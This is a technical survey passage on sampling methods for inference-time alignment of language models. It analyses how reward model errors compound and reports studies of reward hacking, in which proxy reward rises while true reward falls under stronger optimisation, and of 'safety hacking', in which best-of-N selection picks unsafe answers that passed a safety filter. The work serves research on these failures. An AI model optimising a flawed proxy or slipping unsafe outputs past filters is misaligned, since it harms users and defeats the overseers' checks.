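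Golowich and colleagues tested whether the theory's quantities predict the error of a real language model. They used the prompt-switching task described earlier, whose target is the base model's output under a different prompt. In this task, the ideal score of any partial text is the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. They used Qwen3-0.6B as the model and ran SMC with 32 particles.

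In the experiment on misleading scores, the base and target prompts were the same request for a short story, such as a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace. A single draw from the base model would therefore already have been an exact sample from the target. The researchers distorted the partial scores in 50 ways, each favouring a different style, such as a news article. The distortion was strongest at the start and faded to zero by the 64th and last token, so the finished texts got the correct score. All the systematic error therefore came from misleading partial scores early in the text. SMC's error increased with the KL divergence that these scores caused between the intermediate distributions and the ideal ones.

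To study coverage, researchers kept the scores perfect and varied the target across 50 prompts, using 32-token texts. SMC still made errors, which were larger when the target's KL divergence from the base model was larger. On another 50 tasks with imperfect scores, the error fell as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128, and SMC came closer to the target than best-of-N did.

These results support the theory's account of what causes error but not the size of its bound. Golowich and colleagues had to use KL divergence because estimates of the chi-squared divergence were too unstable. The chi-squared values they did see were far larger than the number of particles, yet SMC still made good use of the scores. The error measure compared only the average log probabilities of SMC's texts and true target texts under the two prompts, so it could miss any difference that left these averages unchanged.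 The texts were also short, and the theory predicts the most trouble with long ones. On mathematics problems, a larger divergence often went with more correct answers.

### How small errors compound

Comparing V̂ with the ideal score V is difficult outside such a controlled task, because V depends on all possible completions. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* uses a more local measure, the Bellman error. The ideal score of a partial answer equals the average ideal score after one more step. The Bellman error ε of a process reward model is the largest proportional violation of this rule, so V̂(s) and the average of V̂ one step later differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε.

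Small errors at each step can compound into a very large error over a whole answer. If ε is 0.01 and all the violations are in the same direction, the first score can be wrong by a factor of 1.01^500, or about 145, in an answer with H = 500 steps. If ε is 1/500, the factor is about 2.7. This is why the paper's central condition requires ε to shrink in proportion to 1/H.

The paper proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm that gets within a total variation distance of 1/3 needs time that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2H/3). Every further 100 steps multiply this minimum by about 575 if ε is 0.1 and by less than 2 if ε is 0.01. For SMC, a sufficient number of particles is

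N = L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

where δ is the permitted distance and L is the largest factor by which the score can rise or fall in one step. With L = 2, H = 100 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 12 million particles for ε = 0.01 and 58,000 for ε = 0.001.

This exponential growth is consistent with the polynomial bound of Golowich and colleagues, which takes the total mismatch between V̂ and V at each step as given. A constant Bellman error allows that mismatch to grow exponentially with length. Process reward models therefore need to be more accurate at each step as answers get longer. However, the analysis covers the worst case over all partial answers, and many violations may cancel in ordinary text.

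### When particles and chains get stuck

Sampling error can be severe even without a learned reward model. Several recent samplers target the power distribution, which is proportional to p0(y)^α with α greater than 1. This is a tilted target whose reward is the base model's log probability multiplied by β(α − 1), so the reward of any finished answer is known exactly.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) applies SMC to this target and weights each partial answer s by p0(s)^α. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues point out that this choice ignores how the answer might continue, so the intermediate distributions differ from the target's own distributions over partial answers. Suppose an answer starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and then has ten equally likely endings, or starts with "b" with probability 0.4 and then has only one possible ending. With α = 2, the openings get weights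 of 0.36 and 0.16, so "a" has a 69% share. In the target, each answer that starts with "a" has weight 0.06² = 0.0036, so all ten together have 0.036, against 0.16 for "b", and the correct share of "a" is only 18%. SMC can correct this at the next step, but only if enough particles that start with "b" have survived.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) ran Power-SMC with 64 particles and α = 4. After each resampling, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end the particles shared only six distinct prefixes. On one mathematics problem, raising α from 1.5 to 4 hardly changed the log probabilities of the samples, even though it changes the target a great deal.

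Azizi and colleagues report that Power-SMC runs 7 to 40 times faster than an MCMC sampler with comparable accuracy, but accuracy alone does not show that either sampler has reached its target. Talwar and colleagues replaced random resampling with a rule that, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable of 16 partial answers and duplicates them. On 500 mathematics problems, the rule's accuracy was within one percentage point of Power-SMC's for all three models. On graduate-level science questions, it was 1.5 to 3.2 points lower. At least in mathematics, searching for probable answers seems to explain most of the gain in accuracy.

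One remedy, used by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, is to estimate what follows each partial answer by generating several continuations of it. Talwar and colleagues argue that a related method fails on long continuations, because their log probabilities can differ by hundreds. A difference of 100 makes one continuation about 10^43 times as probable as another, so the average depends almost entirely on the most probable one. Estimating what follows then becomes a hard sampling problem itself.

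Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids intermediate targets if it revises only complete answers, but it may take a long time to move between different kinds of answer. In QAlign, the method of random cuts described earlier, the chance of accepting a revision of equal length is exp((r(new) − r(old))/beta), or 1 if the reward rises. After many revisions have improved the current answer, a fresh attempt usually scores lower. If its reward is 5 lower, the chain accepts it 0.7% of the time at beta = 1 and 0.005% of the time at beta = 0.5.

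Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, warn that the number of steps an MCMC sampler needs to converge can grow exponentially, and that long token sequences make this worse. Their sampler for the power distribution therefore builds the answer in stages, running a short chain on the first block of tokens, then using the result to start a chain on the first two blocks, and so on.

The location of the cuts still matters. In another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) observe that a long answer contains a few important decisions, such as the choice of a proof strategy, followed by many tokens that carry them out. A uniformly random cut usually falls among the tokens that carry out a decision, so the revision rewrites details. They use answers of up to 3,072 tokens, with 16 stages and ten proposed revisions per stage. With uniform cuts, about five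 of the 160 revisions would start early enough to change a decision at token 30. Most of these come in the early stages, before the consequences of the decision are visible. The expected number in the final stage is 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues instead cut where the base model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. To check that these points mark real decisions, they regenerated the rest of an answer 16 times from points with large rises and from points with small ones. The share of distinct final answers was 63% after large rises and 47% after small ones. They also analyse an idealised tree in which every answer contains k decisions and all branches are about equally good. On this tree, their chain needs a number of steps proportional to k, while uniform cuts need at least a multiple of H/b, where b is the position of the first decision.

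On the mathematics problems, the new cuts raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 67.4% to 71.9%. This fits the theory, but accuracy doesn't measure distance from the target. A chain can also stop moving for reasons that better cuts may not fix. Talwar and colleagues ran 400 steps of the original sampler and found that, as α grew, it accepted almost only revisions that raised the answer's probability, and then stopped moving.

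### Biases that more computation does not remove

SMC and MCMC would reach their targets with unlimited computation. Some common procedures would not, because they use an approximation that nothing later corrects.

The simplest example is a sampler that chooses each next token in proportion to p0(v | s) · V̂(s followed by v) and never resamples or rejects. It is exact when the scores are perfect. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* shows that otherwise its total variation distance from the target can be as large as 2Hε, and this sampler has no particles to add to reduce the error. In SMC, the same misleading score would cause only a temporary error. The paper corrects the bias by generating whole answers this way and accepting or rejecting each one with an MCMC rule. In the favourable case where ε shrinks with 1/H, reducing the permitted error from 0.1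 to 0.001 takes roughly three times as many MCMC steps, whereas the paper's bound for SMC requires a hundred times as many particles.

Madhow and colleagues separate the two sources of error in this kind of step-by-step guidance. They bound the error from wrong partial scores by the size of the mistakes in those scores, and only better training reduces it. Rejection sampling can eliminate the error from drawing each step inexactly, but it can take many draws. If r/beta always lies between −B and B, the expected number of draws per step is at most exp(2B). That bound is about 400 for B = 3, and halving beta raises it to more than 160,000.

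Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, are a clear example of permanent bias. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Guidance adds a push towards images with a high reward. The correct push depends on the average of exp(r) over all the clean images that the current noisy image could become. This average plays the same role that V plays for partial answers. It takes a lot of computation, so many methods compute the reward of the average clean image instead. If a noisy image could become a cat that faces left or one that faces right, the average of the two is a blur. The reward model may give the blur a low score even though it would give both clean images a high one.

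Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* that, under mild conditions, this shortcut is wrong for some noisy images whenever the reward has a maximum and is not constant. Replacing the possible clean images with a bell curve around their average can also fail. In that case, taking more samples makes the estimate more precise, but it still converges to the wrong value.

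They also find that the usual way of strengthening guidance, multiplying the push by a constant γ, introduces a bias. To sample from the correct sharpened target, a method must raise exp(r) to the power γ before averaging. Multiplying the push amounts to averaging first and then raising the average to that power. Suppose one noisy image leads with equal probability to clean images with weights of 1 and 3, while another always leads to a weight of 2. With γ = 2, the correct averages are 5 and 4, so the first image should get more probability. The usual rule squares the average of 2 in both cases and treats them as equal. Classifier-free guidance, a standard method that amplifies the difference between a model's predictions with and without a prompt, has the same bias.

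Lowering a language model's temperature is a similar mistake if the aim is to sample the power distribution. It sharpens each next-token choice separately, so in the example with "a" and "b" it would start with "a" 69% of the time instead of 18%, and no later step would correct this. Zhou and colleagues show that the total variation distance between the low-temperature and power distributions can be arbitrarily close to its maximum, even for sequences of two tokens.

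To correct the bias in diffusion models, Geyfman and colleagues draw several possible clean images at every step and average their weights directly. The bias then disappears as the number of samples grows. Drawing ten full samples at each of 100 denoising steps would take 49,500 model evaluations instead of 100, so they use faster models that produce a clean image in one or a few steps.

No method can sample efficiently from some targets. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi prove in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* that sampling from a tilted diffusion model is always efficient when the reward is linear. They also prove that it is intractable for some simple quadratic rewards, including ones that only penalise a single weighted sum of the coordinates for being far from zero.

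## How bad can exact sampling from a flawed target be?

A sampler with none of these faults would draw every answer from p_beta, and any loss of true reward would be objective error. The designer could then change only beta. The parameter lambda = 1/beta is easier to work with. It is zero for the base model and grows as the tilt gets stronger.

### The covariance formula

Let T(lambda) be the average true reward under the target. The logarithm of an answer's target probability is log p0(y) + lambda · r(y) − log Z. As lambda increases, the middle term grows at the rate r(y), and log Z grows at the rate E[r], the average proxy reward under the current target. An answer's probability therefore grows at the proportional rate r(y) − E[r], so answers that score above the current average gain probability and the others lose it. Weighting these changes by the true reward gives

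dT/dlambda = Σ_y p_beta(y) (r(y) − E[r]) r*(y) = Cov(r*, r)

As the tilt strength lambda increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of true and proxy reward over answers drawn from the current target. For the expected proxy reward, the rate is the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative, and the KL divergence from the base model grows at lambda times that variance. If the covariance is negative, a stronger tilt therefore raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same condition.

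In the example where only B is a good answer, the covariance between the proxy and true rewards is the probability of B times (1 − E[r]), where 1 is B's proxy reward. The covariance turns negative when the average proxy reward exceeds 1, which is why the true reward peaked at a beta of about 1.12. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.49 under the base model, so a reward model can look useful on the base model's answers and still do harm at a stronger tilt.

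*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that the total change from the base model, T(lambda) − T(0), equals the covariance, under the base model, between the true reward and the weight exp(lambda · r)/Z. When lambda is large, this weight is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the result can depend on a few answers that an ordinary evaluation would rarely include.

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) shows how far the wrong target lies from the right one. Let e be the reward error divided by beta, and let Var_s(e) be its variance under a tilt whose reward is a mixture, with weight s on the proxy and 1 − s on the true reward. Then

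KL(p_beta ‖ p_true) = ∫ s · Var_s(e) ds, for s from 0 to 1

In the example at beta = 1, the variance is 0.36 under the base model but 0.90 under the tilted target, because the tilt makes C, the answer with the error, more common. The KL divergence is 0.33, whereas assuming the base model's variance throughout would give 0.18.

A bound on the proxy's worst error limits how far the target can fall below the base model. Suppose the proxy is within ε of the true reward for every answer. The target's average proxy reward is at least the base model's, so its average true reward is at most 2ε lower than the base model's, for any beta. Reward models are usually judged by their average error, which gives no such guarantee.

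### How often the true reward can turn

Khalaf and colleagues apply their definition of reward hacking to any procedure with a strength setting, such as lambda or N. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward stays lower.

Their main theorem is that, for any bounded true reward, T either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, provided the procedure meets two conditions. First, raising the setting must shift probability towards higher scores, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with the score. Second, the rate at which the log density changes with the setting must also increase with the score. Exponential tilting and best-of-N meet both conditions.

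This conclusion is too strong. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 for scores from 0.5 to 0.8 and from 0.99 to 1, and 0 for all others. This example meets every condition, but the average true reward under the exact target is 0.31 at lambda = 0, 0.37 at 3, 0.22 at 10 and 0.63 at 100, so it changes direction twice. The proof relies on a result about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as lambda varies, but the function in the proof also depends on lambda.

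The theorem holds if we add the missing condition that the calibration curve has at most one turning point. This curve gives the average true reward of the base model's answers at each proxy score. To see why the condition is enough, suppose the curve rises and then falls. Subtracting any constant c from it gives a function that changes sign at most twice. Averaging this function with weights proportional to exp(lambda · r) cannot produce more sign changes as lambda varies, so T crosses c at most twice and has at most one peak. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that the true reward of best-of-N likewise never has more turning points than the calibration curve.

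With at most one turn in the curve, four regimes are possible. The names are those of Khalaf and colleagues.

| Regime | Covariance under the base model | Calibration curve at the highest scores | True reward as lambda grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Positive | Rising | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Positive | Falling | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Negative | Rising | Falls, then rises |
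| Immediate decline | Negative | Falling | Falls throughout |

Khalaf and colleagues classify the regimes by the curve's slope at the lowest and highest scores. The slope at the lowest scores would matter if the tilt favoured low scores, but a designer starts from the base model, where the covariance between score and true reward determines whether the true reward first rises or falls. If the curve rises over the lowest tenth of scores and falls over the rest, their rule predicts reward hacking, but the true reward falls from the start.

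### Best-of-Poisson

When the true reward falls under best-of-N, the cause could be either the reward or the way best-of-N departs from a tilted target. Khalaf and colleagues introduce a procedure, Best-of-Poisson, for which sampling error is too small to matter much:

1. Draw a whole number n from a Poisson distribution with mean mu.
2. Draw n + 1 answers from the base model.
3. Return the one with the highest proxy reward.

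If proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the returned answer's score u has density (1 + mu · u) · exp(mu(u − 1)). The exponential factor is a tilt with lambda = mu, and the factor (1 + mu · u) comes from the one draw that always happens.

Khalaf and colleagues compare Best-of-Poisson with the exact tilt that has the same average proxy reward. They find numerically that Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is larger by at most 0.007. Because the average proxy rewards match, this excess equals the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson's output from the tilt. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by √(KL/2), so the two distributions are within 0.06 of each other in total variation. Sampling error can therefore change the average true reward by at most 6% of its range. If the average true reward falls by more than 12% of its range between two settings of mu, it must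 also fall between the two matching exact tilts.

The guarantee depends on the scores being uniformly distributed. Replacing each score with its percentile among the base model's answers makes the scores uniform if there are few ties, but it also changes the target to a tilt by rank. If a few raw scores are far above the rest, a tilt by raw score favours those answers much more than a tilt by rank does, and Best-of-Poisson does not approximate the raw-score tilt.

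In a toy example from the same paper, the proxy score x is uniform and the true reward is proportional to x^12 · (1 − x), scaled to a maximum of 1. The true reward peaks at a score of about 0.92 and drops to zero at the highest score. Under the exact target, the average true reward is 0.19 at lambda = 0, peaks at about 0.67 near lambda = 14 and falls to 0.32 at lambda = 80. Even a perfect sampler would therefore lose more than half of the best achievable average by tilting as far as lambda = 80.

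### Evidence from learned reward models

Khalaf and colleagues first tested an artificial flaw. They had a language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as the true reward. Their proxy matched the true reward up to a chosen percentile, between the 80th and the 95th. Above that percentile, they reversed the relation between proxy and true reward. The true reward rose and then fell under both best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N at about 50 draws or more.

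A second experiment used errors that arise in training. The base model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had written 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true reward. The researchers trained much smaller proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences, adding 25% label noise in half of the conditions. They tested the proxies on 800 prompts.

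Reward hacking appeared even without label noise and was stronger with noisy labels or less training data. The true reward fell from the first extra draw in some runs, while in others it fell or stayed level and then rose at large N. Best-of-Poisson showed the same declines as best-of-N, so the proxy's ranking is the likely cause. However, the true reward was another model's score, and the proxies were far smaller than those developers normally use.

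Gui and colleagues examined the calibration curves of 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. Answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in Python programming. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, accuracy started falling at the second draw and dropped by a total of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

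These results suggest that serious failures are uncommon at moderate strength. They provide little evidence about strong tilts, because 32 answers give almost no information about the top 1% of scores, and a tilt by percentile with lambda = 100 takes 63% of its answers from that top 1%. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested, because a defect in the top fraction δ of scores is nearly invisible until N approaches 1/δ.

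*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) varies lambda in ARGS, a method that adds a reward to each next-token choice. There was no hacking at lambda = 0.5. At higher values the average reward rose, but the win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, dropped below 40%. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented this. ARGS does not sample exactly from p_beta, so some of the decline could be sampling error.

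### Heavy-tailed reward error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty need not protect the true reward, even though it discourages large departures from the base model. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and consider how quickly the probability of very large errors falls with their size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a.

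Suppose the base model's answers have an error above t with probability exp(−√t), which is heavy-tailed. Now raise the total probability of errors above 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and leave everything else in proportion. This adds about 1 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.009. Raising the probability of errors above one million to 1 in a million also adds about 1, with a divergence of only 0.001. If the probability of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, each change would produce a divergence of about 1. The divergence is much smaller in the heavy-tailed case because the base model already gives huge errors more probability.

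Kwa and colleagues prove in general that when the base model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays almost unchanged when the divergence is this small. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. The name can mislead, because the theorem shows that an enormous proxy reward can come with almost no real improvement over the base model, but does not predict answers that are worse than the base model's.

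When the scores r have heavy tails, Z, the average of exp(r/beta), is infinite at every beta, so the tilted target p_beta does not exist. A real language model with a length limit has finitely many answers, so Z is finite. But a few answers with extreme scores can still dominate Z, and an exact sampler would then return mostly those answers.

The result is different if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The weight exp(lambda · r) then splits into a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error, so the true reward and the error remain independent under the target. Their covariance stays zero, and Cov(r*, r) equals the variance of the true reward. A variance can't be negative, so by the covariance formula T can never fall. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward also has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as beta approaches zero.

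They then examined the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, and the KL divergence would have been 13.35 because Llama was so unlikely to write that sequence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, but it found no way to get a huge reward at a low KL divergence.

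Earlier experiments nevertheless found that true reward falls when developers optimise against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails in practice, for example because answers with large errors have features that are bad in themselves.

Gui and colleagues later refined the role of the tails by studying best-of-N as N grows without limit, with a bounded true reward and an error independent of it. With a normally distributed error, the true reward approaches its maximum. With a Laplace error, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off between the base model's average and the maximum. With heavier tails, it returns to the base model's average, because an extreme score then almost always reflects an extreme error. In their simulations, this return could take far more than 512 draws when the tails were only slightly heavy.

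Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalises large increases in probability more heavily. In the example with a threshold of 10,000, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 82, while the KL divergence is 0.009. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence limits the rise in proxy reward for heavy tails like those in this example, but limiting it does not make the remaining rise reflect better answers.

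"Heavy tail" has another meaning in some of this literature. Hsu and colleagues use it for a bounded reward with many answers near its maximum, not for rare, enormous errors.

### When worse answers have noisier scores

An unbiased, light-tailed error can do more damage than catastrophic Goodhart if its size depends on the quality of the answer. Suppose half of the base model's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The proxy adds normally distributed noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. This proxy ranks a good answer above a bad one 67% of the time.

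For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the average of exp(lambda · r) over answers with true reward v is exp(lambda · v + lambda² · σ²/2). In the exponent, the true-reward term is proportional to lambda, but the noise term is proportional to lambda². Under the exact target, the share of good answers rises from 50% to 54% at lambda = 1/3, returns to 50% at lambda = 2/3, then falls to 38% at lambda = 1 and 1.8% at lambda = 2. A large lambda strongly favors very high scores, and most of those belong to bad answers because their scores are noisier.

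Gui and colleagues prove the same effect for best-of-N. With normal noise, the true reward converges, as N grows, to the level at which the noise is largest, even if that level is below the base model's average. In one simulation, the true reward ended below that of random selection. In another simulation where best-of-N failed, the reward model had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, which would look respectable in a standard evaluation.

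### When the safety filter is wrong too

Developers often put a safety filter before the reward model. The filter removes answers that it classifies as unsafe, and the reward model chooses among the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses what happens when both are imperfect. It defines safety hacking as selecting an unsafe answer that passes the filter.

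The filter's mistakes determine how many unsafe answers get through, and the reward model's mistakes affect how often the sampler picks them. For an exact sampler, the unsafe share grows with lambda whenever the unsafe answers that passed the filter have a higher average proxy reward, under the current target, than the safe ones.

In a toy problem from the paper, 39% of the base model's answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. Among the answers that pass, the true reward is 0.8 for safe ones and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The proxy adds normal noise to these rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. Wachi and colleagues ran constrained best-of-N, which returns the answer with the highest proxy score among those that pass the filter. As the number of draws increased from one to 8,192, the rate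 of safety hacking rose from 2.3% to 99.96% and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

This failure occurs even with exact sampling. If we restrict the base model to answers that pass the filter and tilt it exactly, the unsafe share starts at 2.5% and falls slightly until lambda = 0.63. It then rises to 24% at lambda = 3, 83% at lambda = 4 and 99.5% at lambda = 5.

Wachi and colleagues also show that small average errors don't guarantee safe answers. In their example, two possible answers pass the filter, one safe and one unsafe, and the unsafe answer has base probability ε. The reward model overrates the unsafe answer by ξ and makes no other mistake, so its root-mean-square error is ξ√ε. The filter's error shrinks in the same way. For ε = 0.0001 and ξ = 1, the reward model's error is only 0.01, but best-of-N returns the unsafe answer half the time with about 7,000 draws, and an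 exact sampler does so at beta = 0.11.

They then tested language models on 714 harmful prompts, with 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 acted as the filter, and a separate classifier decided which answers were really unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With Skywork, a newer reward model, the rate fell to 6.8% on the same answers and filter.

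The researchers separated prompts where only unsafe answers passed the filter from those where an unsafe answer beat a safe one. At N = 256, the first group accounted for 1.6 percentage points with either reward model, and the second for 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork. The increase with Beaver therefore came from how it ranked the answers. These figures depend on the classifier's accuracy, and the increase is far smaller than in the toy problem.

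Wachi and colleagues prove that limiting the chi-squared divergence from the filtered base model limits how much selection can raise the share of unsafe answers. But even picking at random from the accepted answers, without using the reward, would return unsafe answers as often as they occur among the accepted ones.

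## Does a more exact sampler amplify reward errors?

Beta sets how strongly the target p_beta follows the proxy reward, and the sampler determines how much of that tilt appears in the samples. If the target favours bad answers, a sampler that moves only part of the way from the base model to the target may do less harm than an exact one. In the running example at beta = 0.5, single draws from the base model had higher true reward than exact samples. We can find out when this happens by holding beta fixed and changing only how closely the sampler approaches p_beta.

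### The N-times limit

Suppose a procedure draws N complete answers from the base model and returns one of them. It can return an answer y only if y is among the draws. Each draw equals y with probability p0(y), so the output distribution q must satisfy

q(y) ≤ 1 − (1 − p0(y))^N ≤ N · p0(y)

The middle expression is the probability that at least one of the N draws is y. The argument doesn't depend on the selection rule, so the same limit applies to best-of-N, soft best-of-N and every other way of choosing among N draws, however wrong the reward is. The limit also holds for sets of answers. If the base model's answer is in a given set with probability ε, the procedure's answer is in that set with probability at most Nε.

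An exact tilt has no such limit. It multiplies an answer's base probability by exp(r(y)/beta)/Z. Huang and colleagues point out that this factor can be exponentially large in R/beta, where R is the range of the reward.

Suppose a region of bad answers has base probability 0.0001, and the reward model scores each of them 15 beta higher than every other answer. The exact target multiplies the region's odds by e^15, about 3.3 million, so the region gets 99.7% of the probability. Soft best-of-N with the same reward and beta returns a bad answer at most 0.16% of the time with 16 draws, and about 63% of the time with 10,000. If the true reward is 0.8 for ordinary answers and 0 for bad ones, the average true reward is 0.80 with 16 draws, 0.30 with 10,000, and 0.002 under exact sampling.

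With 16 draws, the sampler's total variation distance from the target is at least 0.995. This is very poor by the standards of sampling theory, but the user is protected because the sampler fails to reach the target. Rejection sampling does reach it, but only by drawing until it accepts an answer, which takes 9,970 draws on average in this example.

In general, the exact target multiplies a region's base probability ε by a factor A, the average of exp(r/beta) within the region divided by Z. Whenever A is greater than N, the exact target gives the region more probability than any choice among N draws can. In this example, A is 9,970. Because the region's probability under the target, Aε, cannot exceed 1, A is at most 1/ε, so a small N protects only against errors that are rare under the base model. If 5% of ordinary answers contain an overrated mistake, 16 draws will include at least one such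 answer 56% of the time.

The condition does not depend on the true reward. Suppose that the region contains the only correct proofs and that the reward model is right to score them 15 beta higher. Then 16 draws find a correct proof 0.16% of the time, while a sample from the exact target is correct 99.7% of the time. The limit therefore blocks discoveries as much as errors, and a designer who relies on it for safety gives up whatever the base model rarely writes.

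The limit also depends on choosing among complete, independent draws. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects several times during generation, and each selection can multiply the probability again. Suppose a bad answer needs an odd opening and then an odd ending, each with probability 0.01, so that the region's base probability is still 0.0001 and its excess reward is still 15 beta. Best-of-100 returns such an answer 1% of the time. If SMC instead generates 100 partial answers and resamples once, halfway through, at least one of them has the odd opening with probability 63%. Ideal partial scores are about 33,000 times higher for that opening than for any other, so almost every copy then shares it, and the chance that at least one of the 100 copies gets the odd ending is again 63%. SMC therefore returns the bad answer about 40% of the time, for the same amount of generated text.

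Two rounds of selection can raise an answer's probability to at most N² times its base probability, instead of N times. QAlign, the MCMC method that cuts answers at random points, can exceed the N-times limit for a similar reason. It keeps the opening of a high-scoring answer and rewrites the rest. Better partial scores and better proposals make both methods more exact, but if the final reward is wrong, they also make them better at finding answers that it scores too highly.

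### A fixed target can help first and harm later

In the example of the bad region there are only two levels of reward, and soft best-of-N moves steadily towards the target as N grows. With three levels, the true reward can rise and then fall even though beta never changes. The running example shows this at beta = 0.5, where only B is a good answer and the reward model overrates C:

| Draws N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | No limit |
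|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward of soft best-of-N | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

With two draws, C is among the candidates only 19% of the time, so the choice is mostly between A and B, which the reward model ranks correctly. With 16 draws, C is present 81% of the time and is usually selected. The best result, 0.46, comes from a sampler that is still far from its target. At beta = 1 the decline is slight, from 0.40 at four draws to 0.38 in the limit.

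Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, find the same pattern in a model simple enough to solve. A regression model predicts a number by sampling from a bell curve, and soft best-of-N at a fixed temperature selects among the samples. The proxy reward is minus the squared distance from a judge's preferred value, and the true error is the squared distance from the correct value. When the judge's value is close to the correct one, the error falls steadily as N grows. When it is far off, the error falls to a minimum at a finite N, then rises. The lower the temperature, the closer the judge's value must be to the correct one for the error to keep falling as N grows.

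Their formula for high temperatures suggests why the gain appears with fewer draws than the loss. To leading order, selection among N draws reduces the error by an amount proportional to 1 − 1/N. The next term increases the error by an amount proportional to (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N), and this increase is larger when the judge's value is far from the model's average prediction. With two draws, the leading-order reduction is already half of its limit for large N, while the increase from the next term is zero.

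Halder and Pehlevan also tested language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard test set, and Mistral-7B judged them using a deliberately simple prompt. At a fixed temperature, accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of draws. With a much better reward model, which checks each step of a solution, the error of best-of-N fell almost steadily as N increased. They present these experiments as qualitative support for the theory. That is fair, since language models do not produce bell curves. Still, this is the most direct evidence on the question, because the declared target stays fixed while the sampler approaches it.

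### Three ways to spend more computation

Extra computation can be used to bring the output closer to a fixed target, to strengthen the tilt toward high reward, or to search for the single highest-scoring answer. A reward error has very different effects in these three cases, and most experiments on "more compute" do not test the first.

We can compare them by keeping the bad region's base probability at 0.0001 but reducing its excess reward to 5 beta. The exact target now gives the region a probability of only 1.5%, because the excess reward is too small to make up for the low base probability. The table shows how often each procedure returns a bad answer.

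| Draws N | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N, excess 5 beta | Soft best-of-N, excess 15 beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| 148 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.3% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4% | 63% |
| No limit | 100% | 1.5% | 99.7% |

Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so it returns a bad answer whenever it draws one, regardless of the size of the excess. When the excess is 5 beta, the exact target gives the bad region a probability of 1.5%. Soft best-of-N levels off at that value, while best-of-N exceeds it from N = 148 onwards. A designer with such a reward model and a large budget would do better to approach the fixed target than to keep taking the maximum. When the excess is 15 beta, the fixed target offers almost no protection and the two procedures are about equally bad.

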